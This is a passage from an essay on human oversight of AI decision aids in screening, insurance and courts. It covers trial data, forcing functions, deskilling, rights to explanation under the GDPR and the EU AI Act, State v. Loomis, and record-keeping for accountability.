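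The breast-screening trial that Buijsman cites used this kind of review. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women, each without seeing the others' results. If any of them flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The researchers could then work out what each combination of first readers would have found:

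| First readers | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI system found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval 0 to 9%), with slightly fewer recalls. They also found 15 more cancers than the AI system did as the only first reader, but recalled 680 more women who did not have cancer, or about 45 for each extra cancer. A screening programme might reasonably decide either to add the radiologist or to use the AI system as the only first reader.

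At the hospital, a flag from either reader led first to a discussion among radiologists, not straight to further tests as Buijsman says. The radiologists could see the AI system's score and marks, so they still had to decide how far to rely on it. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that they recalled 14.2% of the women whom a radiologist had flagged, but only 4.6% of those whom the AI system had flagged. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag. The radiologists seem to have demanded much stronger evidence before accepting an AI flag, and they may have dismissed some cancers as a result. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious nudged them towards dismissing the flag. A hospital with only one radiologist reading each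 mammogram might therefore get different results.

Other studies report different effects on the number of cancers found when AI has this role. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, a study of an existing screening population, replacing one radiologist with AI reduced reading by 41.4% but slightly reduced the number of cancers found. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated the role with British mammograms and found 17.7% more cancers with 32% less reading time. When the researchers ran the same AI system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they found they would have to reset its threshold.

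Using AI as an independent reader is clearly better for preserving radiologists' judgement than using it to recommend answers, because radiologists still have to search each of their images unaided. But they may get less practice than before. If a hospital replaces half of its radiologists' readings with AI and keeps all its radiologists, each reads half as many images. If it instead employs half as many radiologists, each gets as much practice as before, but fewer are available to take over if the system fails.

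### Does sorting cases already decide some of them?

In Buijsman's insurance case, an AI system scores health claims. The company pays high-scoring claims automatically and checks some of them afterwards. An employee judges the remaining claims without seeing their scores, and approves many of them. This means only a person may refuse a claim, and that person can give reasons.

This works well because the two mistakes have such different consequences. A customer who is wrongly paid will not demand an explanation, and the company can absorb the loss or pass it on in slightly higher premiums. There is still a risk that employees will be suspicious of the claims they receive, because they know that none of them got a high score. The company tries to prevent this by presenting these claims as complicated ones that need human attention. Customers whose claims go to an employee may also wait longer,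 so if the system gives one group lower scores for no good reason, that group suffers even if the employees are fair.

Medical screening has no obvious equivalent of approval, because referring a healthy person causes worry and unnecessary tests, and clearing a sick person can be fatal. Suppose the service lets its aid clear the 5,000 people with the lowest scores, five of whom have the condition. This halves the professionals' reading and loses at most five diagnoses, which may be worthwhile. But those 5,000 people have received an automated decision, and the five wrongly cleared will not know they have anything to challenge.

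The service would also find it hard to notice if the number of missed people rose from five to fifty. If it fully tested a random 250 of the 5,000 and all were healthy, the rule of three would still give a 95% upper limit of 60 missed people among the 5,000. To show with the same confidence that there were fewer than ten, it would need to test about 1,500 people and find them all healthy.

Sorting can instead determine how much attention a case gets. In the MASAI trial, only the mammograms with the highest risk score got a second reader. A screening service can sort cases this way without letting the aid clear anyone by itself. The trial in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* used AI to choose women for an additional MRI scan. Each woman it didn't choose still had an ordinary mammogram read by two radiologists.

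Buijsman's proposal therefore need not reduce accuracy where a later test can settle the disagreements. The aid's flag justifies the test, and the test result gives the professional a reason for the diagnosis. The proposal is harder to apply to a five-year prognosis or a parole decision, because no further test will settle the matter in time. A parole board could have an aid suggest questions to ask instead of displaying a risk score, but if the score is more accurate than the board, the board may make more mistakes without it.

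### Making people think before they accept advice

If the service does show the aid's answer, it can try to make professionals think about the case first, using what designers call cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), these come from medicine and aviation, where people use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", or have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

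Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them online with a simulated AI system. The 199 participants saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The AI system recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The results for picking the right ingredient were:

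| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing measures | 57% | 27% |

When the AI system was wrong, the three forcing measures prevented a little under half of the damage, and all three did about equally well. But they made no real difference to overall accuracy, and everyone still did worse than the AI system alone, which had an accuracy of 75%.

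The table implies that this is because the measures made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. A quarter of the questions had wrong advice, so when the advice was right, people who saw it immediately must have been correct about 72% of the time, and people with forcing measures about 67%. At those rates, forcing helps only if the aid is wrong in more than about one case in five. If the aid were wrong in one case in ten, forcing would lower accuracy by two or three percentage points. These are rough estimates from one experiment with laypeople, but they are a reason to test a forced pause before imposing it on everyone.

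The forcing measures may add little time. A 30-second wait on each of the service's 10,000 cases adds up to 83 hours a year. Getting people to accept the measures may be harder, because participants found them more complex and, when the advice was wrong, did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy hard thinking gained the most from the measures, but liked them less than just seeing the advice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the measures only where they are likely to improve the decision. The service could add a pause when the aid's score is close to its threshold, although this would not catch mistakes the aid makes with a high score.

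Partial explanations are another way to make people do some of the thinking. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people a suggested answer with a full explanation, a partial one, or none. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. In both tasks, as in the mazes that Vasconcelos used, people could complete the explanation and check the answer themselves. A radiologist who sees half the areas that influenced an opaque system can't work out the other half, so the result may not apply to scans.

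Measures of this kind often fail. In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Training can also make results worse. Buijsman describes an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4 on a business problem for which it lacked important information. Consultants who used it without training did 16% worse than those who worked alone, and those who first took a short course on using it did 29% worse. Those who took the course may have copied GPT-4's answers more readily.

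### Practice without the aid

Professionals can also practise unaided, but the evidence for most kinds of practice comes from elsewhere:

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting, partial explanations | Tested with AI, in short experiments on laypeople |
| Independent reading | Tested with AI on real patients, but not for its effect on skill |
| Regular unaided sessions | Common sense and aviation; no test as a remedy for AI deskilling |
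| Simulators | Borrowed from aviation |
| Feedback on outcomes | Helps people learn in games and other tasks; little evidence from screening |
| Staged access for trainees | Inferred from short learning experiments |

Switching the aid off on some days may not be enough. The Polish doctors had many such days and their unaided detection still fell, though the cause is unclear. Unaided sessions will probably work better if professionals know that their answers count and soon learn which were right.

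Airline pilots use simulators to practise emergencies that they may never meet in the air. A screening service could similarly have its professionals practise on past cases with known outcomes, shown on the usual screen. If the service has 20 professionals, each sees about 500 people a year, 25 of whom have the condition. A monthly session of 20 past cases, half of them positive, would give each professional another 120 positive cases a year, with immediate feedback. At an hour a session, this would take 240 hours of staff time a year across the service. Because the condition is much more common in these sessions than in the clinic, professionals might start to refer too many people, so the service should tell them the true rate and monitor their false alarms.

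The sessions should cover reasoning as well as spotting shadows, since the airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual skills better than their mental ones. Before seeing the outcome of a case, a professional could write down what would change their mind about the case. Some sessions should also include mistakes the aid has actually made, and at least one a year should be a rehearsal for a day when the aid is unavailable.

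Feedback from current patients is slower but more relevant. If professionals record their own answer before they see the aid's, the service can later send each of them the cases they got wrong, along with both answers and the outcome. It should send these automatically, because people tend to prefer looking at their successes.

Trainees need more protection than experienced staff, because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. A service could introduce the aid in stages:

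1. The trainee judges cases without seeing the aid's output. The aid runs in the background, and a supervisor checks every disagreement before the service sends the patient home.
2. After passing an unaided test, the trainee sees the aid's output, but only after recording an answer and a reason.
3. After a second test, the trainee works under the same rules as everyone else.

In the first stage, patients still benefit from the aid while the trainee does the work that teaches the skill. The tests need enough cases to distinguish stronger trainees from weaker ones. With 100 positive cases and a pass mark of 75, a trainee who finds 80% of positive cases in the long run passes about 91% of the time, and one who finds 70% passes about 16% of the time. The test also needs a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a trainee could pass by referring every patient.

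No published experiment has tracked trainees in a scheme like this over several years. The closest evidence is the Turkish trial, in which pupils whose chatbot gave only hints avoided the harm to learning.

### Having to defend a decision

Managers rarely have a set of past cases with right answers. A manager deciding how to handle a conflict between two employees, for example, will never find out how the alternative would have gone. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) describes work by Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues on this kind of practical judgement, which people build up through experience, reflection and dealing with others.

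Some argue that generative AI can either weaken or strengthen managers' judgement. Managers under heavy time pressure are likely to use AI as a shortcut, ask fewer questions and learn less about their staff and customers. Managers who know they will have to justify a decision may use it to test their assumptions. Because AI systems often can't explain their answers well, these managers have to find the missing reasons themselves, which develops their judgement.

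The idea is interesting because it makes opacity useful in the right circumstances. But the model is theoretical, and Lindebaum and colleagues have not tested whether accountable managers develop better judgement. A manager who has to defend a decision can ask the AI system to write the defence, which would take much less effort than thinking it through. Having to defend a decision is more likely to help if the manager must answer questions in person and has enough time to prepare.

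To test whether managers keep their judgement better when they expect to be questioned, an organisation could tell a random half of them that colleagues will question them about their next ten decisions. A few months later, all the managers would work through new cases without AI, and experienced colleagues would grade their reasoning without knowing who was in which group. Half of each group could also work to a tight deadline, to see whether time pressure cancels any benefit.

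### A one-year plan for the screening service

A sensible starting arrangement for the service is to have professionals record an answer on every case before they see the aid's, and to have a colleague review disagreements. It keeps everyone practising, although it means up to 1,800 extra reviews a year. The service still has to check that it works:

| Part of the plan | What the service does |
|---|---|
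| Baseline | Before launch, 20 professionals each judge 22 people with the condition and 88 healthy ones, without the aid |
| Unaided sample | Professionals' first answers on all current cases, and the monthly sessions with past cases |
| Measure | Every quarter, time per case and the share of confirmed cases that the first answers had flagged; after 12 months, a second test as hard as the baseline |
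| Trigger | In the second test, the professionals find at least 22 fewer people than in the baseline, out of 440 |

If the professionals' skill hasn't changed, chance alone will set off this trigger about 3 or 4% of the time. If their unaided sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 72%, the trigger has about an 86% chance of detecting the drop. These figures assume that the professionals don't all judge the same 22 people. The service also has to compare false alarms in the two tests, because professionals who have become less willing to refer people will find fewer cases even if their skill hasn't changed.

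The quarterly figures give an earlier warning. Professionals who know that the aid will read every case after them may take less care over their first answers. If the share of confirmed cases that they flagged in those answers drops by ten percentage points from one quarter to the next, the service should bring the second test forward. A drop is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that their judgement has declined, because the share also depends on which of the aid's flags the reviewers send for testing.

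The right response depends on which result has fallen. If only the professionals' first answers have got worse, the likely cause is reduced effort, so the service should give them more time per case and make sure they hear about their mistakes. If the test result has fallen too, but not at clinics without the aid, the professionals need practice, perhaps weekly sessions for three months followed by another test.

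The service doesn't have to switch the aid off in the meantime, since patients may still be better off with it. But professionals who haven't regained their earlier level should not review disagreements or supervise trainees. If too few recover to do that work, the service has lost its check on the aid and should bring in outside reviewers before it keeps using the aid.

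## Giving reasons for decisions and answering for errors

The screening service will miss some people however well it arranges the work. Suppose it clears a woman of 58, and two years later another hospital finds that she has advanced disease. She asks why it cleared her. The manager could reply that 99.4% of the people the aid clears are healthy. This is true, but it would also be true if the laboratory had mixed up her blood sample, so it doesn't explain why the service cleared her.

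### Do people have a right to reasons even when results are good?

A defender of opaque aids might think the manager's reply is enough. Buijsman compares this view to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. On this account, a system of criminal trials is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a verdict is justified if the court followed the system's rules. By analogy, a patient whose case the service gets wrong has no complaint if the service rarely makes mistakes.

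But courts also give defendants a chance to hear the evidence and answer it. This probably prevents some wrong verdicts. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, whom Buijsman quotes, think defendants should have this chance even when the court would reach the right verdict without hearing from them. Buijsman also discusses three philosophers who make similar claims about AI.

Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people need explanations for "informed self-advocacy". They need to know the rules well enough to pursue their goals under them, and to spot mistakes or injustices in past decisions and get them corrected. Someone refused a loan might want to find out what to change before she applies again, and to check that the bank didn't confuse her with someone else.

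In the same year, Bram Vaassen emphasised autonomy, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals. If the bank can't tell the applicant what counted against her, she can't sensibly choose between paying off a debt and looking for a better-paid job. Even if the bank refused exactly the right people, she would have less control over her life than someone who knew why they were refused.

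Seth Lazar (2024) argues that organisations gain power over people when they use AI to make decisions about them. He thinks that in a democracy those who hold this power must have the proper authority and follow legitimate procedures, and that explanations help citizens keep the power in check. On this view, a benefits office could lack legitimacy even if its AI system made everyone better off.

Public reason is Rawls's idea that people who hold political power should justify its use with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Jocelyn Maclure argued in 2021 that opaque AI cannot meet this standard when the stakes are high. In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva (2023) replies that Maclure's argument can be read in two ways, and that neither reading supports a general demand for explainable medical AI.

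It could mean that patients have a right to decisions from people who know how the system works. The familiar objections are that people disagree about what counts as an explanation, that the available tools often fail to improve understanding, and that human doctors are opaque too. It could also mean that the state must give the public reasons for allowing a system. A regulator can do that by showing that the system is accurate and safe, without explaining any particular output. Da Silva concludes that doctors may use at least lower-risk opaque systems that have passed rigorous tests.

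Da Silva is persuasive about what a state must do before it lets hospitals use a system. But the woman with advanced disease wants to know whether somebody made a mistake in her case, not why a regulator approved the aid, and Vredenburgh's argument fits that request better.

### Is it enough to publish a system's aims, data and error rates?

Michele Loi and colleagues (2021) and Buijsman (2024) proposed that organisations publish what a system is for, how its makers turned that aim into technical targets, and how well it meets them. Organisations would also publish the system's biases and evidence on whether human oversight and complaints procedures work. They could do all this without explaining how the system reaches its outputs.

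Publication largely meets Lazar's concern. If the screening service announces its threshold and says it expects to miss about 50 people a year, citizens can demand a lower threshold or object to the aid altogether. Da Silva thinks a state should make a public case for the system, and publication can also provide that case.

It helps Vaassen's loan applicant less. Even if the bank publishes a list of the facts it considers, she won't know how much debt to pay off. The applicant in the LIME example could have repaid $7,000 and been refused again.

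Publication is least useful to someone who wants to challenge a decision that has already affected them. From the service's figures, the woman learns that 50 of the 8,600 people the aid clears each year have the condition. There are several possible reasons why she was one of them:

- Her disease was at too early a stage to show on the scan.
- The laboratory gave the service somebody else's blood result.
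- She once had an operation that makes scans harder for the aid to read.

The published figures would look the same in each case, but the service should respond differently to each. It can do little about the early disease. A mixed-up sample means another patient also has the wrong result, and a problem with the operation is a reason to stop using the aid for everyone who has had that operation.

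Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, whom Buijsman cites, list four things people should be able to contest: the data, possible bias, the system's performance, and the division of work between the system and the professional. Buijsman adds the reasoning. Published figures help people contest bias and performance, and the woman's own file would help her contest her data and the division of work, but neither necessarily reveals the reasoning.

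To get round this, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer suggested in 2021 that people who object to a decision propose a different rule, which the organisation then tests against the existing one. A refused applicant could propose, for example, that the bank ignore debts under $5,000. Buijsman replies that when the system is opaque, nobody knows exactly which cases the existing rule accepts. The bank could show that the new rule would have accepted this applicant, but it would struggle to say what was wrong with the existing rule.

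Professionals have a better way to give people reasons, which doesn't require explaining how the aid works. According to Babic and colleagues, the philosopher Scott Robbins argues that the decision needs an explanation, not the person or machine that made it. A professional might tell the woman, "Your blood marker was normal and I saw no shadow on the scan." She can check both claims, and another doctor can judge whether they justified sending her home. The aid's opacity matters much more if the professional's only reason was that the aid had cleared her.

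### Who is responsible when the aid is wrong?

If the service did make a mistake, the woman may also want somebody to answer for it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias warned that machines which learn could create a "responsibility gap". The argument is roughly this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour.
2. Nobody can fully predict the behaviour of a machine that learns.
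3. So for some of the harm that these machines do, nobody is responsible.

Step 2 is true of single cases but much less true of totals. The service's manager can't know which people the aid will miss next year, but tests have shown that it will miss about 50. The manager can therefore answer for the choice to use the aid, the threshold, and how often the service checks the aid's performance. A gap remains only for kinds of harm that reasonable testing would not have revealed.

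Peter Königs doubted in 2022 that these gaps are a serious problem, arguing that people who believe in them haven't made clear when they occur or why they would matter. If the service compensates the woman and fixes the fault, it isn't obvious how she is harmed by nobody being to blame. Some victims want a person to admit fault, but that is no reason to blame someone when nobody is at fault.

Buijsman leaves open whether there are ever cases in which no one is responsible. The more serious problem for the service is probably that an opaque aid's mistakes are hard to trace. Without knowing the cause of a mistake, the service can still pay compensation, but it can't do much to protect the next patient.

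In practice, people may be too quick to blame someone. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in Elish's version the human operator takes the blame and the technology is protected. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel went out because the system had sent the signal to close it, so the operators thought the valve was shut. Much of the blame fell on them.

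The trusting professional described earlier is in a similar position. With the 90% aid, this professional misses about 50 people a year, about 45 of whom the aid had wrongly cleared. The professional's name is on all 50 decisions. If the service allows forty seconds per case and complains about overrides, it is unfair to treat all 50 as the professional's personal mistakes.

Fear of blame could also lead professionals to accept advice they have good reason to doubt. They can defend following wrong advice by pointing out that the hospital chose the aid and that tests supported it, but they have no such defence for overruling correct advice.

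### Can human oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also found that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision. Front-line staff then become responsible for faults that should have led the agency to fix the system or not buy it.

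Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that people can oversee it as the agency plans. The public should then be able to review this evidence and reject the plan.

The evidence on oversight is mixed, which supports Green's demand for proof. Training didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan from ChatGPT's errors, but adding a radiologist to the AI system in the Swedish study of independent readings led to 15 more cancer diagnoses. An agency that relies on oversight should therefore test its own arrangement, as the screening service does before launch.

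A test before launch can go out of date if the overseers lose their skill. To answer for a decision, a person must be able to say why it was reasonable and what would have changed their mind. A professional who can no longer judge a scan unaided can do neither. If the woman asks whether a high blood marker would have made a difference, they would have to run the aid again to find out. Wood and Rebera note that people "in the loop" may also lack the understanding or the time to intervene. Better information or more time can solve those problems, but won't help someone who has lost the skill to judge.

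Such a professional can still answer for having followed the procedure. The organisation has to answer for the judgement itself, and it shouldn't use the professional's signature as evidence that an expert reviewed the case. Its decisions may also count as automated under the law.

### European law in December 2026

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, except when they consent, a contract requires the decision, or legislation authorises it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, people can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. The rules are stricter for health data. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these automated decisions.

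Because of the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 can also bind an agency that only calculates a score, if banks give that score a determining role.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what Article 15 of the GDPR requires in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency believes that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

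*The Right to Explanation* (2025) describes Articles 13 to 15 as mainly giving people information about automated decisions, without a substantive right to a detailed explanation. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, that reading seems too narrow, at least for decisions under Article 22. The ruling also favours rerunning the model with one fact changed, rather than showing people a SHAP display.

These rights mainly concern solely automated decisions. If a bank employee genuinely weighs the score before deciding, the applicant may have no right under the GDPR to learn how the score was calculated, though she can still ask for a copy of her personal data. Oddly, an organisation that takes human oversight more seriously may therefore owe people less of an explanation.

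Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 partly closes this gap. It lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that an organisation took on the basis of the output of certain high-risk systems, including decisions made by a human (European Commission, *Article 86*, online edition of the Act). The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which it can do even when the system is opaque if its staff had their own reasons. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 itself contains no separate right to have a decision changed.

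The right covers most uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. A diagnostic aid is normally high-risk under Annex I instead, because it is a medical device. The woman the screening service cleared would therefore probably have to rely on medical law and her right to see her records.

The Act also requires human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override their outputs, and stop them. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also monitor how each system works and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

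Neither article explicitly requires anyone to test whether overseers can judge cases unaided. "Necessary competence" could reasonably include that ability, since a person who can't judge a case can hardly know when to override the system. The experiment in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard.

These oversight duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates are now:

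| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for Annex III uses such as hiring and lending | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for Annex I products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 kept its original date because it is in a different chapter, but it is unclear how much it achieves for now. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect, unless their makers significantly change the design afterwards. A bank that refuses someone a loan this month could argue on either ground that it owes no explanation under Article 86.

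The exemption could last for years. It covers a type of system, not just the copies already in use, so a recruitment aid that a company buys in 2029 could still be exempt if the maker had first sold the same design in 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities. A buyer who wants the protections of Articles 14 and 26 before then should write them into the contract.

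### State v. Loomis

American courts have held a secret score to a much lower standard. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. The judge mentioned his high-risk COMPAS score, among other factors, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because he could not test the score's accuracy when the company that owns COMPAS would not reveal how the software weighs its inputs.

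The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had enough other reasons for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required any report containing the score to include a warning to judges about the score's limits, including its secrecy and doubts about whether it treats minorities fairly.

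The condition about independent reasons is sensible, and resembles Robbins's idea that the decision is what needs an explanation. But Loomis could check only whether the inputs were true, and had no way to argue that the formula gave one of them too much weight. The judges couldn't check the weights either. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

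In the Dun & Bradstreet case, by contrast, the agency had to disclose its trade secrets at least to a court or an authority. A woman disputing a €10 phone contract got a stronger right to an explanation than a man facing six years in prison, though the two cases aren't fully comparable because the GDPR does not cover criminal sentencing.

### What to record for each decision

An organisation can give honest reasons for a decision years later only if somebody wrote them down at the time. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, gives the example of a clinician who overrules a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be unable to show what the clinician saw, what confidence score the screen displayed or which version of the model was running. A record with only the words "approved by a human" would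 not supply those details.

The screening service should keep the following for every case:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The inputs as they were at the time, including any missing ones | Whether the data were wrong or incomplete |
| The aid's output, score, threshold and version, and any explanation on the screen | What the advice was, and whether a later version would differ |
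| The professional's own answer and reason, locked before the advice appears | Whether anyone judged the case independently |
| The final decision, with the reason for following or overriding the advice | What the patient can dispute |
| The time spent, and the number of cases that day | Whether the professional had a fair chance to notice a mistake |

The professional's first answer is especially valuable because it can't be a rationalisation of the aid's advice, as a reason written after seeing that advice might be. The record of working conditions protects staff, since without it a detailed file could make it easier to blame them for errors they had little control over.

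If the extra notes take a minute per case, staff will spend about 167 hours a year on them. The service can't save time by writing them only for people who complain, because nobody knows in advance who will. Staff may start pasting in the same sentence every time, so a supervisor should read a random sample each month and check that the reasons mention facts about the patient.

The seller's logs may record what the aid recommended, but not what the professional thought before seeing it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for privacy professionals, says organisations often wrongly assume that the seller will keep the necessary evidence.

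Article 26 will require organisations to keep an AI system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months is far too short for screening, where a missed case may come to light years later. The service should keep its records for as long as a patient could reasonably bring a challenge, with strict limits on who can read them. Its contract should also require the seller to keep old versions of the aid working, so that the service can rerun disputed cases.

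With these records, the service can investigate the woman's case properly. Her file shows that a professional cleared her before seeing the aid's advice, and wrote "normal marker, no shadow on scan". The aid gave her a score of 0.31, below its threshold of 0.50. The service checks the blood result with the laboratory and finds that it belongs to another patient. With the correct result, the same version of the aid gives her a score of 0.62, so it would have flagged her.

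If the blood result had been hers, the service would have looked next at the scan. It could have mixed her scan with others and shown them to radiologists who didn't know that she later fell ill, to see whether they noticed a shadow. As it is, the service can tell her what went wrong, and it has to contact the patient who received her result.
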